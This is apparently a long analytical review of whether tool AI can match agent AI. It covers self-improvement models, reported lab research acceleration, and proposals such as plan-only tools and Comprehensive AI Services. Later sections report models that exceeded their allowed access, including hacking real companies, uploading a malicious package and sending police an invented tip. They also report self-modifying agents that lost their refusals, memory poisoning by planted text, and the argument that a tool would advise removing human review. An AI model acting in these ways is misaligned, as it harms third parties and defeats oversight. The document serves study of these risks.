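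The theorem does not apply to thresholds because the average of two step functions has two steps, so their set is not convex. The worst case can also be too pessimistic. If the function rises by 0.1 between two points 0.1 apart, its values between them are already known, and an adaptive program can measure elsewhere. For randomized algorithms, Krieg and colleagues report problems in which adaptive choice reduces the error by a factor that grows roughly like √*n*, or even *n*.

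Choosing what to look at therefore helps most when only a few of the possible measurements would be informative and earlier answers reveal which ones. Questions that take several searches are like this, since an agent that has found the architect's name can identify the one page worth reading among millions.

Branwen's better examples concern data that can be collected only by acting. Suppose a robot arm grips an object only after ten correct movements in a row, with ten options each time. A random sequence has a one in ten billion chance of success, so a data set of random movements contains almost no successes. An agent that can tell after each movement whether that movement was correct needs at most 100 attempts. Without such intermediate signals, simple trial and error fails too, as Branwen concedes about the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare.

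An agent that acts also encounters the results of its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. Branwen notes that Go programs trained only on human games can have serious difficulty with moves so bad that no human plays them. Suppose such a program has a 0.1% chance of making a bad move in a familiar position, and its first bad move leads to unfamiliar positions where all its later moves are bad too. It will average about five bad moves in a game where it makes 100 moves, and nearly four times as many in a game where it makes 200. A program that has practised in those unfamiliar positions and recovers at once will average only 0.1 bad moves per 100.

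### Premises 3 and 4: choosing a design and paying for the choice

Branwen sees no principled difference between setting a dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random) and setting the number of layers. People usually leave the number of layers out of automatic searches because they expect it to make the search too hard. On this view, premise 3 is close to true by definition, since a program can vary anything an engineer can. Programs have chosen layers, learning rates, learning rules and their own control code, but in most of those experiments the program designed another system rather than itself. That matters for whether improvements compound, but a company that wants a better product can still adopt the new design.

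Designing a network differs from searching the internet mainly in how much time and computation it takes to get feedback. A search engine replies within a second, but a program has to train a network to find out whether its design is good. Suppose a short trial uses 1% of the computation of a full training run and the program makes 100 trials. Together, the trials use as much computation as training the final network. If the new design reduces the computation per answer by 10%, and answering users' questions takes 20 times as much computation as training over the product's life, the design saves the equivalent of two training runs. For a network that answers few questions, the trials would use more computation than the design saves.

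Branwen admits that learning to choose is harder to implement, can take more data and may require much more computation during training. Branwen claims that performance is better in the end, but that claim does not specify how long the improvement takes. These demands have fallen since the first examples in Branwen's essay. Zoph and Le's controller began with no knowledge of networks, whereas a language model has been trained on text about thousands of designs before its first trial.

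Some critics cite the first widely used chatbots in favour of tool systems, because these chatbots got most of their ability from predicting a fixed collection of text, with only a little RL afterwards. A comment under *AGI isn't just a technology* replies that people wrote the text, so a model that predicts it learns to imitate agents. By that standard, the early version of AlphaGo that predicted human moves was also an agent, but *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* calls it a tool. The more natural conclusion is that learning from a fixed collection made it practical to learn choices later.

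### Premise 5: a tool system cannot get the same gains

An agent can design a network that is a pure tool. For example, the image networks that Zoph and Le's controller designed only classify photographs. AlphaGo needed self-play to become superhuman, but a program that only shows a human player the best move could use the resulting network. In both cases, an agent's choices improved the network before anyone used it, so users can benefit without an agent.

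*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that in the automation of AI research, agents are "useful products, not necessary components". Drexler expects specialised programs to take over the steps of development one at a time, such as proposing algorithms, training networks and testing them. Each improvement would become available to all the other programs, so the technology as a whole would get better at improving itself without any single program having to rewrite itself or act outside the laboratory.

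Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence, since people often call both "intelligence". A frozen network learns nothing new but may be extremely competent. Most of Branwen's examples show that agents learn better, but the conclusion that tool systems will be less intelligent also requires that they be less competent.

The designer does not have to be much of an agent either. The classical optimiser TPE, which tuned Karpathy's small language model about as well as a strong language model did, is an agent in the broad sense, but it could only set 14 numbers. Critics of Branwen's essay have argued that tuning hyperparameters or picking training examples is very far from full autonomy and poses hardly any danger. This is compatible with Branwen's claim that such choices make an AI more intelligent. But if harmless choices provide most of the gain, people can get it without building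 the kind of agent that worried Karnofsky.

A person can even approve the choices and keep most of the benefit. In the threshold example, a tool system could display 31 evenly spaced points, wait until someone has labelled them, and then display 31 more within the remaining interval. Each round divides the interval by 32, so two rounds with 62 labels divide it by 1,024, the same precision that binary search reaches with ten labels in ten rounds. This takes about six times as many labels as binary search, but still about 94% fewer than random sampling.

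The best reply is that an AI chooses how to use memory and outside software while it is answering, so nobody can make those choices in advance. Suppose a question takes five searches, and each result could lead to any of 20 queries. Preparing for every path would mean storing 20^5 = 3.2 million paths for this one kind of question, while an agent runs only five searches. Preparation also can't supply an answer that depends on an email that arrived this morning. Consistent with this, Search-R1's lead over a single automatic search was larger on multi-step questions than on single-fact ones.

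This reply is right about the information but not about the skill. Before anyone used Search-R1, Jin and colleagues trained it to choose queries, and its parameters can stay frozen while it searches. If a tool system may run harmless searches on its own, as Karnofsky allowed, it can have the same skill and information. The table sorts the choices by when the system makes them.

| Choice | When the system makes it | Can a tool system have the gain? |
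|---|---|---|
| Architecture, hyperparameters, learning rule | Before anyone uses the product | Yes, because the finished network can be a tool |
| Training data | Before anyone uses the product | Yes, for the same reason |
| Notes in its own memory | While answering | Yes, if they only affect later answers |
| Searches and calculations | While answering | Only if it may run them without approval |
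| Experiments, purchases, messages | While working on a task | Only if a person carries them out |

A finished tool also becomes outdated, unlike an agent that keeps learning. How much this matters depends on how quickly the subject changes. A tool that developers retrain every week is never more than about a week behind, which is fine for recognising photographs but useless for avoiding a traffic jam.

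YouTube's recommendations are an awkward case for both sides. According to Branwen, YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by REINFORCE to account for the later effects of each recommendation. The work's lead author called it the largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system still only displays a list, so by Karnofsky's definition it is a tool, even though the improvement came from reinforcement learning. But it picks the list for its effect on the viewer, which is what Yudkowsky feared from systems that choose how to display a plan.

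Drexler's separation between development and product has also become harder to maintain. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after his report, notes that the report omitted foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Today, the same language model can design a network, write the code to train it and answer a customer's question. Developers can still run the language model without tools, but they have to restrict it on purpose, whereas a network that only classifies photographs has no other abilities to restrict.

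### The person who approves each step

For actions that a person must carry out or approve, a tool system mostly loses time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the loss. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a job takes 90 minutes of AI work and 10 minutes of human review. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 9 + 10 = 19 minutes instead of 100, so it is 5.3 times as fast. The review still takes 10 minutes however fast the AI becomes, so the job can never become more than 10 times as fast.

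| Speed of the AI | Total time with review | Speed-up with review | Further speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 minutes | 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 times as fast | 19 minutes | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 minutes | 9.2 | 12 |

The last column shows why the pressure to remove the person increases as the AI improves. Branwen makes this argument about high-frequency trading, where if a human accounts for half of the delay, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. Eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by about 11% (100/90 ≈ 1.11), slightly more than the 10% maximum the essay gives in another example.

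Delay can also lower the quality of results. An agent that runs five-minute experiments completes 288 in a day. If each one first needs ten minutes of review, it completes 96. With random search, the best of 288 designs ranks on average in about the top 0.35% of possible designs, and the best of 96 in about the top 1%. This loss is small if most of the designs are good.

Amdahl's law applies to one job from start to finish. A company with many jobs can let the AI start the next one while a person reviews the last, although each reviewer can still check only six an hour. The company could also review a random tenth of the jobs, which would cut the average review time to one minute per job and the average total from 19 minutes to 10.

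Drexler distinguishes between people who participate in a process, people who guide it by setting goals and judging results, and people who monitor it for danger. Only participation has to slow the process down. This is a good answer to the claim that speed requires giving up human control, but it doesn't make the faster system a tool. If people only guide and monitor, the AI acts without their approval, which makes it an agent by Karnofsky's definition.

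Drexler accepts that competition will favour direct AI control in fast tactical tasks such as missile guidance and financial trading. He expects people to keep control of strategy, where there is more time and more at stake. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader short of time can pick one quickly. A strategy may also include fast reactions that people approved in advance.

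Whether the review is worth its time depends on how many errors it prevents. Branwen describes how this changed in advanced chess, in which human players use chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. A reviewer who catches half of an AI's errors but spoils 1% of its correct answers does more good than harm only if the AI is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

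### Would a planning tool recommend becoming an agent?

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a sufficiently clever tool system would advise people to abandon the tool design. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. One of those resources is the system itself, which may be better at the work than anyone else. For almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the system into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this openly or as a side effect, for instance by having someone copy the software into an agent, or by ensuring that people consult the system constantly and always follow its advice.

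An ordinary scoring rule could produce such a plan, as Amdahl's law illustrates. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, the job in the example takes 10.9 minutes with human review and 0.9 minutes without it. A planner that ranks plans only by speed will put the one without review first, even if nobody designed it to value its own freedom.

One objection in the comments on Armstrong's post was that the argument requires a system that can represent changes to itself. Google Maps, for example, can't recommend becoming a driver, because it only compares routes. Another commenter suggested giving the tool a limited task, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping. The reply was that telling the system to suggest a plan and stop restricts what it does after answering, but not what the plan contains. A defender of the argument claimed that it certainly holds for some simple imaginary designs,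 but admitted that the real question is how far it extends to actual systems.

The argument also depends on what the score includes. If the person values keeping control, or if the score counts the chance that the agent does something harmful, the plan may no longer score highest. Drexler proposes judging advice by how well it would work if the person accepted it. A system trained this way doesn't score higher by making a plan look better than it is, because the score doesn't depend on how likely the person is to accept it. This addresses Armstrong's worry that the tool might hide its plan's real purpose, but not his main point, since becoming an agent may really be the plan that works best if accepted.

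A person can refuse a model's recommendation, but the history of language models suggests that people often need no persuading to extend what the models can do. One commenter on *AGI isn't just a technology* was surprised by how little agency the models showed for their apparent intelligence, and said that theorists had not predicted this. Another replied that within weeks of gaining access to OpenAI's model in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Companies later gave their models internet access, plug-ins and the ability to run code. People made these changes without a model's recommendation because they already wanted systems that could do the work for them.

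## Whether self-improvement compounds

Companies have begun to use AI models to help build the next ones. If each improvement makes the next one easier to find, agents that help with their own development could keep widening their lead over tool systems. If each improvement is smaller than the last, the lead will level off, and developers of tool systems can adopt most of the results.

### A model of repeated gains

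Let the first round of self-improvement raise performance by *g*, and let every later round add *r* times the gain of the round before it. After *n* rounds, the total gain is

G*n* = *g* (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*n*−1)) = *g* (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

The shorter form holds unless *r* is 1, when the total is *n* × *g*. If *r* is 0, the first gain is the only one. If *r* is between 0 and 1, gains continue but shrink, and the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*) without passing it. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and if *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

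The table shows the totals for a first gain of 10 points.

| Rounds | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 61 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 100 | 159 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 200 | 573 |
| 50 | 20.0 | 500 | 11,639 |

A short experiment can rarely show whether *r* is below or above 1. After five rounds, the total gain is 45 points with *r* = 0.95 and 55 points with *r* = 1.05, and noise in the tests could easily hide that difference. Yet the first process can never gain more than 200 points in total, while the second has no limit.

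The value of *r* also depends on the unit. A program that doubles its speed every round, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, gains 1, 2 and 4, so *r* is 2. If speed is measured in doublings, the program gains one each round, so *r* is 1. The length of each round matters too, because the model measures gains per round, not per month. If *r* is 1.1 but each round takes 20% longer than the last, the total still grows without limit, but the gain per month falls by about 8% each round.

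### Improving an agent and building its successor

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold may finish a round of improvement in minutes, but its parameters stay the same. A laboratory that uses agents to build a successor can change the parameters, the architecture and the training data, but a round takes months and people decide what to train.

The best evidence so far on whether an agent's self-improvement compounds is that the editing procedure hyperagents evolved on two tasks also worked on a third. This shows that *r* is greater than 0, but not that it reaches 1. A faster pace of work at the laboratory is only partly evidence that agents have an advantage over tool systems, because researchers would also work faster with a tool system that displayed good code for them to run.

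### The ceiling of a frozen model

In September 2026, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, proved a simple limit on agents that keep revising their own work. If a quality score V cannot exceed 1 and round *t* raises it by η*t*, then

η1 + η2 + η3 + … ≤ 1 − V0

where V0 is the starting score. An agent that starts at 0.6 has 0.4 left to gain, so at most 40 rounds can each add 0.01 or more. Eventually, the gains must shrink towards zero.

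However, the limit is not necessarily fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools let the same hands do more, but they don't make the hands more skilful. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check repairs it couldn't check before, even though its parameters haven't changed.

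They conclude that a frozen model has a final ceiling, but that its progress toward that ceiling can be uneven or even speed up. They assume both that the ceiling exists and that a new scaffold can widen what the agent can reach. They cite a consistent result from Xue and Yang, who found that letting a language model design its own improvement process worked better than more rigid methods when the model was strong, but worse when it was of medium strength.

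Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also gave an agent four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues from SWE-bench Lite. They tested a stronger and a weaker Claude model with three kinds of feedback, and ran each combination five times per issue, for a total of 1,650 runs. The gain from each extra round shrank towards zero.

This result is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks, because the issues that remain after each round are fewer and harder. Even if all the issues were equally hard, an agent that always fixed 40% of what was left would fix 22 of the 55 in the first round, then about 13, 8 and 5. Each gain would be 0.6 times the previous one (*r* = 0.6), even though the agent's ability never changed.

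Records of real programming have the same problem. In 401 work sessions with AI agents, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next. But it fell in the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so the pattern may reflect how any software project winds down. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the matter, but did not run it. It would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve at all.

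Adding agents is another way to try to raise the ceiling. Choosing the best of several agents' answers can't exceed the best agent's ceiling, though it may reach it sooner. A majority vote can beat every single agent if fewer than half of the agents fail on each task. In the researchers' experiment, a majority of the 30 agents failed on 23 of the 55 issues, and all 30 failed on some issues. All the agents used models from one company, so a more varied group might do better.

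### Agents that design training algorithms

A laboratory can get past the frozen model's limits by training a new one. *AI4AI-Bench*, which Chi, Li and colleagues published in August 2026, measures whether agents can improve training algorithms. They argue that such improvements matter most for compounding. Hardware limits how fast low-level code can run, and good training text is finite, but every later training run can use a better learning rule. The optimiser Adam, for instance, has made training cheaper since its invention.

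Inheritance alone does not make *r* greater than 0, though. A learning rule that saves 10% of the computation on every future run is a one-time gain that lasts. The gain compounds only if the saved computation, or a better model trained with it, helps someone find the next improvement.

The benchmark has ten tasks, each built around the code of a real research project, such as training a language model by RL or removing unneeded weights from one. The agent gets four hours on one GPU to rewrite the training algorithm and can test its ideas on a substitute for the final measure that takes less compute. Its code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a program that the agent cannot access scores the resulting model. The project's original algorithm runs under the same conditions.

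Chi and colleagues convert every result to a common scale, on which 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. The unit makes a large difference here too. On the weight-removal task, reducing perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 covers 71% of the distance to a perfect perplexity of 1. On a logarithmic scale, which Chi and colleagues consider the proper measure, the same reduction covers 30% of the distance, so the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

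Across 290 attempts by six systems, the average score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent's final algorithm was worse than the one it started with.

Of the 263 attempts that changed anything, 141 adjusted only things such as hyperparameters, training length or model size, and their average score was 0.126. The other 122 changed the learning procedure, meaning what the model learned from or how it learned, and averaged 0.226. When the agents had more time to reason, the share that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% to 64% and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the extra reasoning, which could also have helped the agents avoid mistakes.

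The agents did better than their low scores suggest. A perplexity of 1 means predicting every word with certainty, which no training algorithm can achieve on ordinary text. Chi and colleagues did not measure human researchers, who might also have scored well below 1 after four hours. It matters more that over two fifths of the attempts made things worse, because a laboratory would have to find and discard those changes before they reached a successor. This takes little time and compute when a 12-hour run is enough to test a change, but more when the run takes months.

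### What laboratories report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from 18 November 2026, describes how much of the company's research its agents can do alone. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The rate depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

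Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in which tasks researchers hand over may explain part of the rise in the share its agents complete. If agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, they complete 40% of an even mix. They complete 58% of a mix with 80% easy tasks, without having improved. The success rate could also fall as agents improve, since researchers who trust them more may give them harder work.

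Agents that succeed at 46% of tasks are also far from running a project alone. If a project consists of ten such tasks and any failure ruins it, they would finish 0.46^10, or about 0.04%, of projects. At 90% per task they would finish 35%. Steady progress on single tasks could therefore produce a rather sudden change in how much research agents can do unaided.

Most of the ideas still came from people. Infobae reports that the researchers on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers on later stages credited people with every idea they named.

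The evidence above doesn't measure how quickly the models themselves improve. On OpenAI's own index of benchmark results, its models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025. A similar index by the research group Epoch AI shows a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the two indexes combine different benchmarks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated a larger acceleration at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

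Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In interviews and informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These estimates may be too high. If they are right, something else must be limiting progress. By Amdahl's law, speeding up 45% of a process 12-fold makes the whole process 1.7 times as fast if the rest is unchanged.

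An earlier note by METR (2026) applies similar reasoning to an eightfold rise in code output. One explanation is that writing code became at least 23 times as fast, but researchers had limited use for more code and spent the time they saved on other work. The other is that coding sped up less and the extra code was more valuable. Code output alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

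Even a reliable doubling of the pace would not show that self-improvement compounds. If a laboratory used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20 every year, its progress is faster but still linear, and *r* equals 1. For *r* to exceed 1, the gains have to keep growing, and one year of faster progress is not enough to show that they will.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Agents can propose far more experiments than a laboratory has the computing power to run, so choosing experiments well could matter more than writing code well. Skill at choosing experiments is hard to measure because even experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are good.

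Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. It asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, about two standard errors better than guessing.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers before anyone has run the experiments, so it does not show whose choices would have led to better results. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. In addition, all the proposals concern safety research, and choosing experiments that make a successor more capable may require different knowledge.

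### Two forecasts from November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timeline for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this as AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could keep a team of the world's best people. They all now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

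Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's study. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI sped up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7, which is the figure they use. Even in their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

If "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions, keeps rising in a straight line at its recent rate, a superhuman researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Extending self-reported productivity gains instead gives a date of mid-2028. Neither projection includes any further speed-up from automation, so the 2027 date does not depend on *r* being greater than 1.

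Lifland and colleagues' full model does include such feedback. When they kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. I trust this date less than the simpler ones, because it rests on the few simulations that were very unlikely under the original model. The researchers call their search for the model's errors highly preliminary.

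On the same day, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they expect the speed at which people and organisations change to determine how fast society is transformed. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between these two in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he argues that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less than 50% likely, though "not so far under 50%".

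**Computing power.** Lifland and colleagues cite a calculation by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software can sustain the acceleration without more chips. If ten times as many agents have to share the same chips, they can't run more large experiments, so gains can increase only through better choices of experiment or tests that need less computing power. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress at Anthropic. OpenAI was more cautious in September, when it named computing power as a constraint that could grow as others disappear, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues emphasise bottlenecks in organisations, so they could be right even if chips turn out not to matter.

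**The results of some tasks are hard to check.** METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and the forecast assumes that progress on them carries over to research as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between tasks with a clear measure of success and open-ended ones. In the group's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents had written. But a laboratory can improve a model without publishing anything. Many of its results, such as the loss after a training run, are easy to measure, though deciding which expensive run to start is hard.

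Data from daily work partly support the sceptics. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal records to check forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete. At a success rate of 80%, that length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario or an extension of METR's benchmark trend. But agents that fail at long tasks can still speed up research by doing many short ones, which is how OpenAI's researchers use them.

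Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find drug candidates quickly but clinical trials take years unless regulators and hospitals find faster ways to test drugs. Such delays limit AI's effects on patients much more than they limit an AI company, which can adopt a better training method without asking a regulator. Both forecasts could therefore come true, with a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 while everything outside the laboratory changes much more slowly.

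Institutions can also slow AI research itself. OpenAI paused some of its RL work after a security incident in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that no substantial slowdown will happen, but they argue that one is urgently needed.

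## Proposals to keep AI systems as tools, and the dangers they answer

Developers can leave out some of an agent's capacities instead of slowing all AI research. This usually makes the product weaker or slower, so they need a good reason to do it. Self-modification, external memory and internet access each carry a different danger, and there are documented cases of all three.

### Self-modification and misevolution

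Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. One experiment used AFlow, a program that rewrites the control code around a frozen language model. Over 20 rounds, AFlow looked for code that would solve more programming exercises. After these changes, the share of requests the agent refused in RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for malicious software, fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

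The new control code, which looked harmless, had the model try each task three times and then merged the attempts into one answer, favouring detailed answers. If merging always chose a program over a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did. With a 36.3% chance of refusal on each independent attempt, that would happen 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. The close match may be partly luck, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. The score left out refusals, and unlike some self-editing agents, this one did not game it.

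A model can also become less safe gradually as it trains on data it generates. Every such model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, even though the data contained nothing openly harmful. Two that they tracked over 200 training steps declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Another agent, which operated a computer and chose its own practice tasks, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

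Agents that write their own tools can store a mistake and reuse it. Shao and colleagues gave eight language models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and invited the agent to build a tool, for example to unpack an archive. The second contained a trap, such as an archive that could overwrite system files. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In 34.5% of the second tasks the tool was faulty, and in the other 31% the agent used a sound tool carelessly. These rates don't apply to everyday work, because every pair contained a trap.

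### Errors and planted text in memory

An agent's memory can change its behaviour even if its code and parameters stay the same. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that saved its past actions and the customers' ratings. Its behaviour on ten test queries was stable until about round 50, when it granted an unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety on the test queries had fallen sharply.

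In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. None of the seven language models behaved unsafely without a memory, but with one they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. For instance, a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The researchers designed the histories to elicit unsafe behavior, so the figure measures how susceptible the models are to misleading memories, not how often such memories arise.

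Even a memory of ordinary work can weaken the effect of safety training. A coding agent summarised its strategies from three rounds of repairing software and then used the summaries as guidance. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that led to harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of requests then led to neither a refusal nor harmful code.

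Memory also gives outsiders a way to influence later tasks. Suppose an agent reads a web page where someone has planted the sentence "This supplier has changed its bank account", and saves it as a fact. When the agent has to pay an invoice a week later, the web page is no longer in its context window, and the sentence looks like one of its own notes. Shao and colleagues cite AgentPoison, a 2024 study in which researchers attacked agents by corrupting their memories or knowledge bases.

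### The internet incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of information in a fictional setting. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional company. An internal research model concluded it was working in a copy of the entire internet, and stopped when it discovered that it was not. The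 fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It changed its view after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The models caused harm by single-mindedly pursuing an ordinary task with an open internet connection, and Anthropic found no other goals and no attempt to hide anything.

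Meta and Google had similar cases. Meta's Muse Spark exploited a security flaw in another company's systems and reportedly changed something there, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May but stopped once it identified the systems as real. The testing company Irregular ran both tests and attributed the incidents to the same problem as Anthropic's, so these cases reflect one containment failure that affected several developers. In a separate incident with a different cause, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

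Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes milder cases that Anthropic found in a wider search and disclosed in October. One model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Others submitted real government forms or obtained public data without paying the required fee. While producing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic did not discover it for more than two months. The company judged the overall impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

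### Displaying a plan without executing it

Karnofsky proposed separating the calculation of a plan from its execution, which would have given a person the chance to stop each of these actions. Such a tool system takes no action that could affect the outside world without approval. It keeps any design improvements made before its release, and it can still have a memory and collect data in preset, safe ways.

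The separation protects less against misevolution and corrupted memory. If a tool system displays malicious code, anyone who asked for the code can run it. If the system's memory contains a false bank account number, it will recommend a payment to that account, and the person who approves the payment may have no reason to doubt the account number.

Karnofsky's main argument was about what programmers can build, which leaves open whether customers would choose a tool over an agent. He also suggested in his 2012 critique that powerful specialised tools might arrive first and greatly improve people's ability to prepare for more general AI. This answers the charge that agents would outcompete tools, but only if tools arrive well before agents. Companies now sell agents built on their best models, so tools can no longer have a long head start.

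### Comprehensive AI Services

In a 2019 report, Drexler proposed dividing the work among many systems, an approach he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service has a defined task and limited time and resources, and it stops once it delivers its result. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection can expand to cover whatever a general agent could do.

Suppose a city wants to reduce traffic jams. One AI service forecasts traffic, several others propose plans, and others look for flaws in the plans. Officials choose a plan, and further services adjust the traffic lights within fixed limits. The city still has AI that can forecast, plan, criticize and act. It lacks only a single system that combines a broad goal, a lasting memory and the freedom to pursue the goal by any available means.

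Drexler recommends that services check one another, and that they differ in their training and information so that they are unlikely to collude. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous plans, all three will miss only 0.1% of them. But if all three run on the same language model and have the same blind spots, they could all miss the same 10%. Shared blind spots are a serious problem now that a few general models do most kinds of work.

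A limited task does not guarantee limited effects either. In the Anthropic incidents, each model had one narrow assignment, worked alone and ran for about 10 to 34 hours. The instructions did not state which systems were off limits. A service therefore needs limits on what it can reach as well as on what it is supposed to do.

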